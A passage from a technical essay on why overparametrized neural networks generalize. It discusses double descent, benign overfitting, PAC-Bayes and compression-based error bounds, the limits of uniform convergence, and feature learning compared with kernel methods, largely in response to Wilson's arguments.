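and infinite in between. These expressions come from a theorem by Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*. The theorem also gives the bias. With more features than data, the smallest solution misses a share 1 − 100/d of the signal, where the signal is the sum of the squares of the true weights. The table assumes that the true rule uses only the features in the model.

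| Features (d) | Error due to noise | Share of signal missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 9% |
| 200 | 1.01 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 90% |

Near 100 features, the model can just barely fit the noise, and often only with huge weights. Beyond that point, extra features give it more ways to fit the same labels. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) treats such models as a nested series of classes, each containing the one before. Adding features therefore never increases the overall size of the smallest weights that fit the labels exactly, because a new feature can always have a weight of zero.

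The peak in error depends on the ratio of features to data points, so adding data can also increase the error. With 110 features, going from 50 to 100 data points raises the error due to noise from 0.85 to 11.1.

None of this contradicts the bias-variance decomposition, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. The mistake is in the rule of thumb that variance keeps rising as one adds parameters. Even the peak in test error occurs only because the weights are not regularized. Belkin and colleagues cite a result by Trevor Hastie and others that ridge regression with the best possible penalty removes the double-descent shape, so a classical statistician who followed the textbook advice to tune the penalty would never have seen it.

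### When the second descent pays

The fall in noise error makes very large models look better than they are. At 1,000 features, little of the noise reaches the predictions, but little of the signal does either. If the signal has size S and the noise variance is 1, the part of the error that a better model could avoid is 0.9S + 0.11. Always predicting zero would make this part of the error S, so the large model is better only if S is above about 1.1.

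In general, suppose there are D features in all, each carrying on average an equal share of the signal, and the modeller adds them in random order. Belkin and colleagues show that using all of them beats every smaller model if

signal ÷ noise variance > D/(D − n − 1)

Their illustration has 100 features and 40 data points, with a signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore 25, far above the required 1.7. With no features, the expected squared error is 1.04. It rises to 1.72 with 20 features, partly because the omitted features act as additional noise, and falls to 0.67 with all 100.

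Someone who knows which features matter can do much better. If the squared true weights fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the modeller adds the most useful features first, the same theorem gives an error of about 0.12 with the best 14 features and 0.67 with all 100. The second descent helps when useful information is spread over many weak features and nobody can tell in advance which to keep. This is roughly true of pixels, but not of an experiment in which a scientist has picked a few variables for good reasons.

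### What to count instead of parameters

If error can fall as a model gains parameters, the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity. Wilson recommends effective dimensionality, which is the sum of λ/(λ + α) for some constant α. The λ are the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes how the loss curves around the trained solution, and they measure how steeply the loss rises in different directions. A steep direction adds nearly 1 to the sum, and a flat one adds nearly 0. With α = 1, eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1 and 0.01 give 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.5 + 0.01, or about 2.4. This means that the data have determined roughly 2.4 of the four parameters.

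Wesley Maddox, Wilson and a colleague reported in 2020 that as they widened a network, its effective dimensionality rose and then fell, and that during the second descent, test loss fell along with effective dimensionality. Wilson reports the same for a linear model and says the explanation covers both.

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that effective dimensionality can't explain double descent in linear regression, because it does not decrease once there are more features than data. The algebra supports this. For a linear model, the matrix is XᵀX, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as XXᵀ. Adding a feature never lowers any of these, so the sum cannot fall if α and the scale of the features are fixed. In the example with 1,000 features, the effective dimensionality is above 99, although the error due to noise is only 0.11. The finding about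 networks could still hold, but the linear model does not explain it.

Curth and colleagues argue instead that graphs of double descent put two kinds of growth on one axis. In the 2019 experiment that gave double descent its name, the experimenters added leaves to a single decision tree until it could grow no further, then added more parameters by averaging over more and more trees. Curth and colleagues repeated this on 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits and varied the number of leaves and trees separately. Adding leaves gave an ordinary U-shaped or L-shaped error curve, and adding trees only helped. The researchers could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees earlier or later.

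Curth and colleagues found the same thing in linear regression, where it is harder to spot. Beyond n features, the smallest exact fit is equivalent to compressing all the features into n combinations and fitting n weights to those. Additional features improve the combinations but do not add weights. By changing when they switched between adding combinations and improving them, they could produce several peaks and choose where each appeared. Gerbelot and colleagues describe the same change in what the horizontal axis measures: complexity up to the peak, and after it, how closely a finite model approximates an infinite one.

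Curth and colleagues also propose a replacement for the parameter count. In all these models, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. They square the weights, add them up, average this sum over new inputs and multiply by n, the number of training examples. For a method that averages the labels of the k nearest examples, the result is n/k, so averaging over more examples counts as simpler. The double-descent curves for trees, boosting and linear regression become U-shaped when plotted against this number.

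The effective-parameter measure explains somewhat less than it appears to. For linear regression with constant noise, it equals n times the variance of the predictions, divided by the noise variance. In the example with 100 data points, it falls from about 1,111 at 110 features to 11 at 1,000, which is 100 times the error due to noise in each case. Saying that the model uses fewer effective parameters therefore restates that its variance fell. The account of the two kinds of growth does more to explain why it fell, but Curth and colleagues leave open whether that account extends to deep networks.

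### Where the preference comes from

Wilson chose the polynomial's penalty by hand, whereas Zhang and colleagues' networks predicted well without any penalty. One could therefore object that the polynomial shows what a suitable preference would achieve without showing that networks have one.

In linear regression, at least, training can supply the preference. In the earlier example of a single data point with features (1, 2) and label 5, every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2), so if gradient descent starts from (0, 0), the weights stay on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). Only one exact fit lies on that line, and it is the smallest of all the exact fits. Bartlett and colleagues give the general result that gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero, converges to the smallest exact fit even though the loss doesn't penalize large weights.

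Plain gradient descent on the polynomial's coefficients would therefore find the γ = 1 curve, which gave 0.02 instead of 0.75. But if we first divide each x^j by 2^(j/2), the same algorithm finds exactly Wilson's penalized solution. The two versions can represent the same curves and differ only in how the parameters map onto them. In a network, the architecture determines that mapping. Gerbelot and colleagues call it the biggest contributor to the implicit preference, ahead of the type of search and well ahead of details such as step size and batch size.

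One example is filling in a matrix that has many missing entries but a simple underlying structure. Gradient descent on the entries themselves, starting from zero, would leave the missing ones at zero. Gradient descent on two full-sized matrices whose product is the original matrix can reach the same set of answers, but it tends towards those with a simple structure and can recover missing entries.

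Small weights only partly explain why a model predicts well. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed pictures of handwritten digits before fitting a kernel model, the size of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, but the test error halved. They concluded that the idea of favoring the smallest solution was "only a very small piece of the generalization story".

People also disagree about how much the optimizer matters. Many researchers credit the randomness of stochastic gradient descent with leading networks to good solutions, but Wilson cites two results against this. Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2021) trained large networks on the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness of small batches, and got nearly the same accuracy. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues (2022) drew random weights, without using gradients, until some fit the training data. These networks generalized about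 as well as conventionally trained ones. Wilson concludes that weight settings that fit the data and generalize well vastly outnumber those that fit it and generalize badly, so almost any method will find a good one.

Guessing is hopeless when there are many labels to match, so Chiang's result is probably better evidence about small problems than about large ones. Geiping's result covers large networks but still uses gradient descent, so it cannot show that the solution would be good without it. Gerbelot and colleagues cite experiments in which different optimizers reached the same training error but different test errors. Both sides could be right, since an optimizer can improve a network's predictions without being the main reason they are good.

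Wilson's claim that good solutions predominate fails for the linear model. With 1,000 standard normal features and 100 data points, the labels leave 900 directions in the space of weights undetermined. If we drew every weight from a standard normal distribution and kept only exact fits, each undetermined direction would add about 1 to the expected squared error, so a typical exact fit would be worse than the one with the smallest weights by about 900. Gradient descent from a random starting point of that size would do no better, because it never changes the weights in those directions. Zhang and colleagues note that the loss in a linear model has the same curvature at every exact fit, so flatness can't single out the good solutions either. The good result here depends on starting at or near zero. If good solutions do predominate in networks, the linear model does not reproduce that.

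### When overfitting is benign

Gerbelot and colleagues estimate that researchers understand "about 95%" of double descent. The remaining 5% is why a model can fit noisy labels exactly with so little harm to its predictions. They consider this solved for least squares but call it a big open challenge beyond that.

For least squares, Bartlett and colleagues split the prediction into a simple part that predicts and a "spiky" part that absorbs the noise at the training points and has little effect elsewhere. Suppose there are 100 data points, five strong features with variance 1, and 10,000 weak features with variance 0.001 that are unrelated to the label. The exact fit with the smallest coefficient norm uses the weak features to absorb the noise. Because there are so many weak features, each training point has a nearly unique pattern of them, which a new input will rarely resemble.

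The effect on the strong features is almost the same as that of a ridge penalty of 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The model misses less than 1% of the signal, and the error due to noise is about 0.05 if the noise has variance 1. Least squares on the five strong features alone would have about the same error due to noise, but would not fit the training labels exactly. The warning against zero training error is wrong in this case because the weak features act as a regularizer, an explanation that a classical statistician would recognize.

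Bartlett and colleagues state that, for a broad class of features, overfitting is benign if and only if the data vary strongly in only a few directions and the remaining variation is small in total and spread over very many directions. The example with 1,000 equally strong features does not meet this condition, which is why the fitted model missed so much of the signal.

*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the linear theory by proving comparable results for other definitions of the "smallest" solution and for data that need not follow a normal distribution. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) begins to address networks, whose features change during training. A single step of gradient descent can alter a network's features in a small number of directions. The paper shows that such changes cannot by themselves make benign overfitting harmful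 unless the number of directions grows in proportion to the amount of data.

It is still unclear whether any of this describes real networks. Bartlett and colleagues only conjecture that trained networks split into a simple part and a spiky part. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all the results on benign overfitting in networks require inputs with many more dimensions than there are data points. CIFAR-10 doesn't meet that condition, since it has 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 training pictures. The paper studies inputs whose dimension stays fixed as the data grow, which it considers often more realistic, and finds that overfitting can be harmful in that setting.

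## Whether a bound on error is an explanation

Wilson appeals to proofs as well as to simple models that behave like networks. These proofs establish generalization bounds, which are upper limits on a model's expected error on new data from the same source that hold with a stated probability. Wilson prefers two kinds of bound to the VC bound. Whether they explain networks' good predictions depends partly on how tight they are and on what counts as an explanation.

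### A penalty for long files

The simpler kind is the countable-hypothesis bound. A hypothesis is one fully specified model, such as a network with all its weights filled in. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) ÷ 2n]

R(h) is the expected error on new data, and R̂(h) is the average error on the n training examples. Δ is the range of possible errors on a single example, which is 1 if an answer is either right or wrong. δ is the chance that an unrepresentative training set makes the bound fail. The prior, P, gives each hypothesis a positive weight chosen before seeing the training data, and these weights add up to at most 1. Logarithms are natural. "Countable" means the hypotheses can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and networks qualify because a computer stores each network weight to a limited number of digits.

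The proof has three steps:

1. For one fixed hypothesis, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality shows that the true error exceeds the training error by t or more with a chance of at most exp(−2nt²/Δ²).
2. Choose a separate t for each hypothesis, so that this chance equals P(h) × δ. Solving for t gives the square-root term.
3. Add up these chances. Since the prior weights sum to at most 1, the chance that any hypothesis at all exceeds its limit is at most δ.

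The bounds hold for all hypotheses at once, so they hold for whichever one training picks. A huge hypothesis class does not in itself loosen them, because the penalty depends only on the prior weight of the chosen hypothesis. The bounds hold even if the prior reflects no one's actual beliefs, though a poorly chosen prior makes them loose.

File size supplies a convenient prior. Give each hypothesis a weight of 2 to the power −K, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Nobody can compute K in general, but any file that reproduces the model is at least as long as the shortest program that does. If the file has C bits, then

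log 1/P(h) ≤ C log 2 + 2 log C

The small second term accounts for marking where the file ends. The software that unpacks the file adds nothing to the bound, as long as someone chose it without looking at the data.

Suppose there are 50,000 training examples, error is measured from 0 to 1, and the bound holds with 95% confidence. For a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, the first term is 8,000 × 0.693 = 5,545, the second is 18, and log 1/δ is 3. Dividing the total by 100,000 and taking the square root gives a penalty of about 0.24. If this network makes no mistakes in training, its true error is at most 24%. A network with a million parameters stored at four bytes each takes up 4 megabytes. Its penalty is about 14.9, so the bound is vacuous, because error can't exceed 1. With this much data, the penalty drops below 1 only for files under about 18 kilobytes.

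### Paying for a region instead of a point

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extend the idea from one model to a distribution Q over models. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The errors become averages over Q, and the main part of the penalty becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(Q‖P) = the average, over models drawn from Q, of log [Q(h)/P(h)]

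The divergence measures how far Q has moved from the prior. Suppose a model has a single weight between 0 and 1, and the prior treats all values alike. Specifying the weight to 32 binary digits takes 32 bits. But if any value between 0.5 and 0.625 works equally well, Q can be spread evenly over that interval. The interval is an eighth of the range, so the divergence is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Networks whose weights tolerate a lot of noise therefore get smaller penalties.

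In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy used this to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for overparametrized networks. They trained fully connected networks on 55,000 images of handwritten digits to distinguish 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Then they added random noise to every weight and used gradient descent to adjust both the weights and the amount of noise, making the bound as small as they could. They centred the prior on the random initial weights.

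For six networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters, the bounds on error ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, where guessing would give 50%. The noisy networks' error on test images was only a little over 3%, so the bounds were loose. But a bound based on VC dimension would have been useless with 55,000 examples, because the best available upper limits on the VC dimension of these networks ranged from 26 million to 187 million.

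### How tight the bounds have become

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, returned to bounds based on file size. They restricted training to a limited number of random directions in the space of weights, so that a short list of numbers determined every weight. They also rounded the numbers to a few levels and compressed the list. On handwritten digits, the best file was 0.38 kilobytes and the error bound was 11.6%. On CIFAR-10, the bound was 58.2%, while the best earlier method gave about 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

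Wilson cites a much lower error bound from the same paper, 16.6% on CIFAR-10, as evidence that these bounds can be surprisingly tight. That figure depends on a prior built from data. Lotfi and colleagues, who included Wilson, first trained a network on part of the training set and centred the prior on the result, so the bound penalized only changes made using the remaining examples. They found that the tightest bounds came from making almost no changes, which reduces the bound to little more than a test on held-out images. They concluded that such bounds do not explain generalization, since they place no constraint on what the network learned from the first part of the data. The relevant figure for Wilson's argument is therefore the paper's other bound, 58.2%.

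For ImageNet the bounds are weaker still. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained the first ones by ordinary compression, and Lotfi and colleagues lowered the best error bound only from 96.5% to 93.5%. The 2018 paper estimated that a network with 10% training error and 30% test error would get a sharp bound if it compressed to 30 kilobytes, about a tenth of the size then achievable. For that network, the file-size formula gives an error bound of about 36%.

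Lotfi and others then turned to language models. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) treated each training document as one independent example. This left few examples, and the bounds were non-vacuous only for heavily compressed models that wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counted tokens (words or pieces of words) instead and gave non-vacuous bounds for models with 70 billion parameters. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so these bounds need a different proof. Wilson also reports that Marc Finzi and colleagues (2025) derived bounds consistent with the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, formulas fitted to how a language model's loss falls as its size and training data grow.

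Most of these results cover a noisy or compressed version of the network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) derived bounds for networks exactly as trained. But when *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) computed this type of bound for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the bound on its error was 90.6%, no better than guessing. A bound based on the size of the weights was about 4 × 10²¹%.

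Bazinet and colleagues proposed training a second, simpler model that is easier to certify. The original network's error is at most the second model's error plus the share of inputs on which the two disagree, and disagreement can be measured without labels. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also leave the network unaltered. A network's last hidden layer turns each picture into a list of numbers, and their method labels a new picture by a vote among the training pictures with the most similar lists. The bound adds three rates, all measured on pictures that the relevant network did not train on. For the network ResNet-50, the vote was wrong on 5.7% of pictures, it disagreed with the network on 1.8%, and retraining with a fifth of the data left out changed 1.2% of the answers. Allowing for sampling error raises the total from 8.7% to 12.4%.

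| CIFAR-10 result | What the bound covers | Error bound | Test error of the original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, prior chosen before seeing data | Compressed network | 58.2% | not reported |
| Bazinet and colleagues, compressed second model | Original network | 35.1% | 5.8% |
| Bazinet and colleagues, PAC-Bayes second model | Original network | 28.1% | 5.8% |
| Bazinet and colleagues, second model tested on held-out data | Original network | 17.4% | 5.8% |
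| Göring and colleagues | Original network | 12.4% | 4.3% |

The bounds get tighter as they rely more on held-out data. Even the compressed second model began as a network trained on half of the training set, and the file whose size counted in the bound was only about 30 bytes. An ordinary test gives a tighter bound than any of these. If a network gets 4.3% of 10,000 new pictures wrong, its true error is below about 4.8% with 95% confidence.

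### Real labels and random labels

Wilson claims that PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds clearly pass Zhang and colleagues' test because they give different results for real and random labels. Experiments support this claim. When Dziugaite and Roy trained a network on random labels, its divergence from the prior was 201,131 and its error bound was 1.352, which is vacuous. A network of the same design trained on real labels had a divergence of 5,144. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, every bound they computed was 100%.

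This has to happen because random labels cannot be compressed. Recording a random choice among ten labels takes about 3.3 bits, so recording 50,000 of them takes about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. A network that reproduces all the labels from the pictures must contain that much information, so its penalty is at least about 1.07. Real labels are partly predictable from the pictures, so a much smaller file can reproduce most of them.

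Compressed size answers one of Zhang and colleagues' complaints, that nobody had found a precise sense in which large trained networks are simple. But passing the test does not show that the bounds explain anything, because Zhang and colleagues offered the test only as a way to rule out bad measures. The time needed to fit the training data would also pass, since random labels took somewhat longer to fit.

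Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, set a more demanding standard. They wanted a bound that is small, applies to the network as trained, falls as networks get wider if the true error does, rises with the share of wrong labels, and shrinks with more data as fast as the error does. No bound they knew of met all five conditions, and some did badly on the last. In their experiments with five-layer networks trained on one digit image at a time, ten times as much data cut the test error to about 37% of its former value, but two well-known bounds based on the size of the weights grew almost fivefold.

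Yet an ordinary test on held-out pictures meets all five conditions, because it measures the error directly. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) point out that such a test measures the error after training and explains little about why an algorithm generalizes. They expect a bound to provide a theory that predicts how algorithms will behave in many conditions and helps people design new algorithms.

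### What the compression bounds leave open

By that standard the file-size bounds have three weaknesses. The first is that a bound on a compressed network is not a bound on the original. Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well, that the fact that a network can be compressed is itself informative, and that the newest language-model bounds do not restrict the weights to a few directions. These are reasonable points, but much is still lost on CIFAR-10, where the bound guarantees at most 58.2% error for a task on which networks get about 95% of pictures right. The bound therefore accounts for only part of their success.

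Another weakness is that the bound can be calculated only after the network is trained, because it depends on the training error and the size of the file. Someone choosing between two designs would have to train both, and could then test them instead of comparing their bounds.

A bound could still be useful if it ranked designs correctly, but rankings have been unreliable. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 complexity measures across over 10,000 networks and found surprising failures alongside some promising candidates. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one setting. Lotfi and colleagues admit that their own bounds favour smaller networks, although larger ones tend to generalize better.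 However, Wilson says that recent bounds can tighten as models grow.

The biggest gap is that the bounds take compressibility as given. They show that a network with a small file and few training errors will predict well, but not why training produces networks with small files. Wilson cites work by Micah Goldblum and colleagues (2024) showing that neural networks, especially large transformers, tend towards solutions of low Kolmogorov complexity. But Wilson calls it a "fascinating open question" why this tendency seems to be stronger in larger models.

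### A model that predicts well without a useful bound

Nagarajan and Kolter proved that some models generalize well even though no uniform convergence bound can show it. Bounds of this very common type, which includes the VC and Rademacher bounds, cover every model in a class at once. Zhang and colleagues' experiment had suggested narrowing the class to the models that training produces, but Nagarajan and Kolter showed that even this can fail.

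Their example is a linear model for two classes. Each input has a short signal, which depends only on the label, and a long list of random numbers, which is noise. The model starts with all its weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent. Suppose there are 100 training examples with a million noise numbers each. The model's score for an input is then the sum of two parts, and its answer is correct if the sum favours the right label:

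- The signal always contributes 4 in favour of the right label.
- On a new input, the noise contributes about 0.3 in either direction, so the model is almost never wrong.
- On a training input, the noise contributes about 32 in favour of the right label, because the weights contain a copy of that input's own noise.

If we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set but keep the signals and labels, the noise contributes 32 against the right label, the total is −28, and the model gets every example wrong. The noise is symmetric around zero, so the reversed training set was as likely as the original.

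A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small share of unlucky training sets, at most a quarter in this theorem. But the training sets come in pairs, and avoiding the problem would mean excluding one member of nearly every pair, or about half of all training sets. The bound must therefore cover a model whose true error is almost 0 but whose error on one of the remaining training sets is 100%. It has to allow for a gap of almost 1 between the two errors, even if every model in the class predicts well.

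Nagarajan and Kolter extend the result to PAC-Bayes bounds. The file-size bound's penalty for this model must also be almost 1, because Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between training error and true error in both directions. Setting the noise weights to zero would give a model with a few parameters and an excellent bound, but the theorem implies that no argument of this type can transfer that bound to the original model. In this example, then, a certificate for the simplified model fails to explain the original.

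They found the same behaviour in a network with 100,000 hidden neurons, trained to tell which of two spheres of slightly different sizes a point lay on. They moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label to match. The network did well on random test points but misclassified all the moved points, even when there were about 60,000 of them.

Nagarajan and Kolter state most of the result's limits themselves. The result covers bounds that limit the gap in both directions. A one-sided bound might avoid the problem, though they know of no easy way to construct one. Uniform convergence might also work if training includes weight decay, a caveat repeated in Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021). It is only a conjecture that networks trained on real pictures combine a simple overall rule with small irregularities of this kind. The result also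 does not contradict the classical theorem that learnability requires uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that uniform convergence can still fail to account for a particular algorithm's success on a particular source of data.

The example is still easy to explain. The model predicts well because the signal contributes 4, which outweighs the 0.3 from the noise. An explanation of generalization therefore does not have to be a uniform bound.

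### The same evidence with two different errors

Gastpar and colleagues proved a broader limit on bounds that use only the training set, the trained model and the class of models it came from. When the model is overparametrized, no such bound can be uniformly tight, which they define as close to the true error for every algorithm and every source of data.

A simple example has 100 possible inputs, a class of models that can label them in any way, and a training set containing 50 of them. The trained model labels all 50 correctly. In one case, it happens to be right on the other 50 too, so its error over all 100 inputs is 0. In another case, the true labels of the other 50 are set by coin tosses, so the model gets about 25 of them wrong and its error is about 25%. The training set and the model are the same in both cases, so any estimate based only on them must be off by at least about 12.5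 percentage points in one of the two.

Knowing the training algorithm helps, but it does not always make a tight bound on error possible. A parity function outputs whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a string of bits is odd or even, and any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. If the training data fit several of them, an algorithm has to favour some over others. Its error is 0 if it picks the right one and 50% otherwise. The data can be the same in both cases, and when they are, any estimate of the error based on them is off by at least 25 percentage points in one case or the other. More generally, Gastpar and colleagues show that an algorithm that learns some tasks well from too little data cannot also have a tight bound on every task.

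Gastpar and colleagues themselves set out several replies. One could deny that their definition of overparametrization fits the cases people care about, or that particular bounds belong to the types they rule out. One could also deny that uniform tightness matters, since it is easy to check whether a bound is tight for a given network. The last reply suits Wilson's position well, because Wilson accepts that the bound will be loose when the prior poorly matches the model and claims only that it is informative for models that compress.

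The theorem still shows that an explanation has to draw on facts about the world. In the example with 100 inputs, the two worlds differ only in whether the other labels follow the model's rule. Gastpar and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone proposing a bound should say which data sources or algorithms it is meant for. For pictures, that would mean identifying the regularities that allow a trained network to be compressed. Lotfi and colleagues made a start by shuffling the pixels of the CIFAR-10 pictures. A convolutional network, which looks for patterns among neighbouring pixels, then became much harder to compress and lost its advantage over a fully connected one.

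### A sealed program

Suppose a company sells a program that labels pictures but lets nobody look inside it. The buyer knows only that the program is 1,000 bytes long and labelled all 50,000 training pictures correctly. That is enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the program will mislabel at most 24% of new pictures from the same source.

If the company sold many such programs, the buyer might notice that those fitted to real labels are shorter than those fitted to random labels. This description of how the programs behave would help the buyer predict the length of the next one, even without knowing why the pattern holds.

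An explanation would have to identify which features of the pictures and the training made the program short and accurate, and therefore which changes would prevent this. Göring and colleagues tested one possible cause by making such a change. They trained networks on pictures of house numbers, with a penalty that pushed apart the internal representations of pictures with the same label. The networks still fitted almost all their training data, but their accuracy on new pictures fell towards the 10% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the grouping of similar pictures matters. However, they measure the grouping by how well it predicts the labels of new pictures, which is already a form of generalization. They also leave open how gradient descent produces the grouping.

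The certificate does explain why the program's success in training was not luck. There are fewer than 10²⁴⁰⁹ programs of up to 1,000 bytes, and a program with a true error of 24% would label all 50,000 training pictures correctly with a probability of about 1 in 10⁵⁹⁵⁹. Even among so many programs, it is therefore almost impossible that any with an error that high would label every picture correctly by chance. This explains how we can trust a network that could have memorized its training data to have learned something else, at least if the network compresses that far. To that extent, Wilson is right that older theory covers the case.

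A bound on error does not explain why training found a short program, or which features of a picture the program uses. Two programs of the same length could have the same bound even if one recognized ships by their hulls and the other by the blue water around them.

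## What neural networks do that older methods do not

Wilson denies that neural networks generalize in a special way, but considers three of their features relatively distinctive: they learn their own representation of the data, one design works on many kinds of problem, and low-loss paths connect separately trained networks. Wilson adds that performance by itself is enough to set networks apart, and cites the wide lead that convolutional networks took on ImageNet in 2012.

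### Learning what counts as similar

Most older models have the form

f(x) = wᵀφ(x)

where φ turns the input x into a list of features and w is a list of weights. In a polynomial the features are the powers of x. Somebody chooses them before seeing the data, and training adjusts only w. The last layer of a network is also a weighted sum, but training adjusts the earlier layers too:

f(x) = wᵀφ(x, v)

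Here v stands for all the weights before the last layer. Learning the features from data in this way is called representation learning.

A model with enough fixed features can approximate practically any function, so learning features isn't necessary for flexibility. It matters because the features determine which inputs the model treats as similar. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Every list of features defines a kernel, which multiplies the two inputs' corresponding features and adds up the results. If two pictures get a high score, a label on one strongly affects the prediction for the other.

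Suppose pictures have four pixels in two columns, and the task is to tell which side the light comes from. Picture A has a brightness of 90 in the left column and 80 in the right. Picture B is much darker, with 30 and 20, and picture C has 80 and 90. A and B are both lit from the left, but A's pixel values are closer to C's (a distance of 20) than to B's (a distance of 120). A model that learned the single feature "left minus right" would give A and B the same value, 10, and C a value of −10.

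*Deep Kernel Learning* (2015), which Wilson co-wrote, describes a similar test on real faces. The researchers rotated photographs of 40 people by random angles between −90 and +90 degrees, trained models on 30 of the people to predict the angle, and tested them on the other ten. A Gaussian process that compared raw pixels had a root-mean-square error of 16.33 degrees, against about 52 for always answering zero. A Gaussian process trained together with a convolutional network, whose outputs it compared, had an error of 6.07 degrees. Its kernel gave high scores to faces at similar angles, a pattern the pixel kernel did not show.

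The comparison is not quite fair, because the pixel model used only 1,000 labelled pictures and the other used 12,000. A third model also used 1,000 labelled pictures, but took its features from an older type of network that had learned from unlabelled pictures as well. Its error was 6.42, so most of the improvement probably came from the features.

Wilson makes the bolder claim that a network can accurately predict a 60-degree rotation after seeing only distant angles. The face experiment does not test this, because its training pictures covered the whole range of angles and only the people in the test pictures were new.

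Theorists define feature learning precisely, and *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) contrasts their definition with the looser usage of researchers who look inside networks for recognizable concepts. For any two inputs, one can calculate how much a small training step on the first would change the network's output for the second. These values define a kernel, and a network learns features if the kernel changes during training. This definition can show that a network's criterion for similarity has changed, but not what the new criterion is.

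### A case with a proof

In some settings, such as very wide networks with large starting weights, the kernel hardly changes and the network behaves like a model with fixed features. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) cites an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which such a fixed kernel was over 20% less accurate than a fully trained network, and proves that the gap must be large for some problems.

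In their problem, each input is a list of d random numbers from a normal distribution. The label is a polynomial of degree p, plus some noise, but it depends on only r directions in the space of inputs. With r = 2, for example, it could depend on just two weighted sums of the d numbers. Nobody tells the model which two. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of examples needed is

- d^p for a standard fixed kernel
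- d²r + dr^p for a two-layer network

With 1,000 inputs, two relevant directions and degree 4, this is a trillion examples for the kernel and about two million for the network.

The network gets this advantage from a single step of gradient descent on its first layer. The contributions of different examples to the gradient add up along the directions that affect the label and mostly cancel out along the others. Damian and colleagues set the weight decay so that this step erases the random starting weights and leaves only the gradient. Every neuron then responds almost entirely to the two relevant directions, so training the output layer is a small problem in two dimensions. Another task that depends on the same two directions needs only about r^p examples, however large d is, because the network can reuse the first layer.

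The lower limit applies only to kernels that treat all directions alike. A kernel built around the right two directions would do well, but building it would require knowing those directions in advance. The proof also requires the polynomial's curvature, averaged over the inputs, to be nonzero in every relevant direction. The polynomial z³ − 3z does not meet this condition because its second derivative, 6z, averages to zero. For some polynomials that don't meet it, Damian and colleagues argue, partly by a heuristic, that gradient descent needs at least about d^(p/2) examples even if only one direction matters.

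Proofs that learned features outperform fixed ones long assumed a particular distribution of inputs. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, gave the first proof without that assumption. The task is to detect whether at least one of m conditions holds, where each condition requires certain bits in its own block to have certain values. A two-layer network can learn this task for any distribution of inputs, and the logarithm of the time it needs grows roughly as m^(2/3). If a fixed list of features works for every such task, the logarithm of its length must grow at least in proportion to m. The network's advantage is in computation, not in the number of examples, and the theorem guarantees it only for sufficiently large problems.

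### Kernels can learn too

Wilson replies that such comparisons nearly always assume a fixed kernel. Wilson's example is *Backward Feature Correction* (2020), which proves that deep networks can learn certain layered functions from far fewer examples than any kernel method. But people have been learning kernels from data since at least 2004, and the model that predicted the angles of faces was a kernel method.

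That model is weak support for the reply, because it got its features from a neural network. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, provide better support with a method that contains no network:

1. Fit an ordinary kernel model to the data.
2. Measure how sensitive its predictions are to each input variable.
3. Stretch the variables that matter, shrink the others, and fit the model again to fresh data.

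They tested the method on inputs of 200 variables, each +1 or −1, with the label x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ plus noise. An ordinary kernel model still predicted badly with around 40,000 examples, but its sensitivities identified the three relevant variables with far fewer. After reweighting, the method outperformed the neural networks they trained for comparison.

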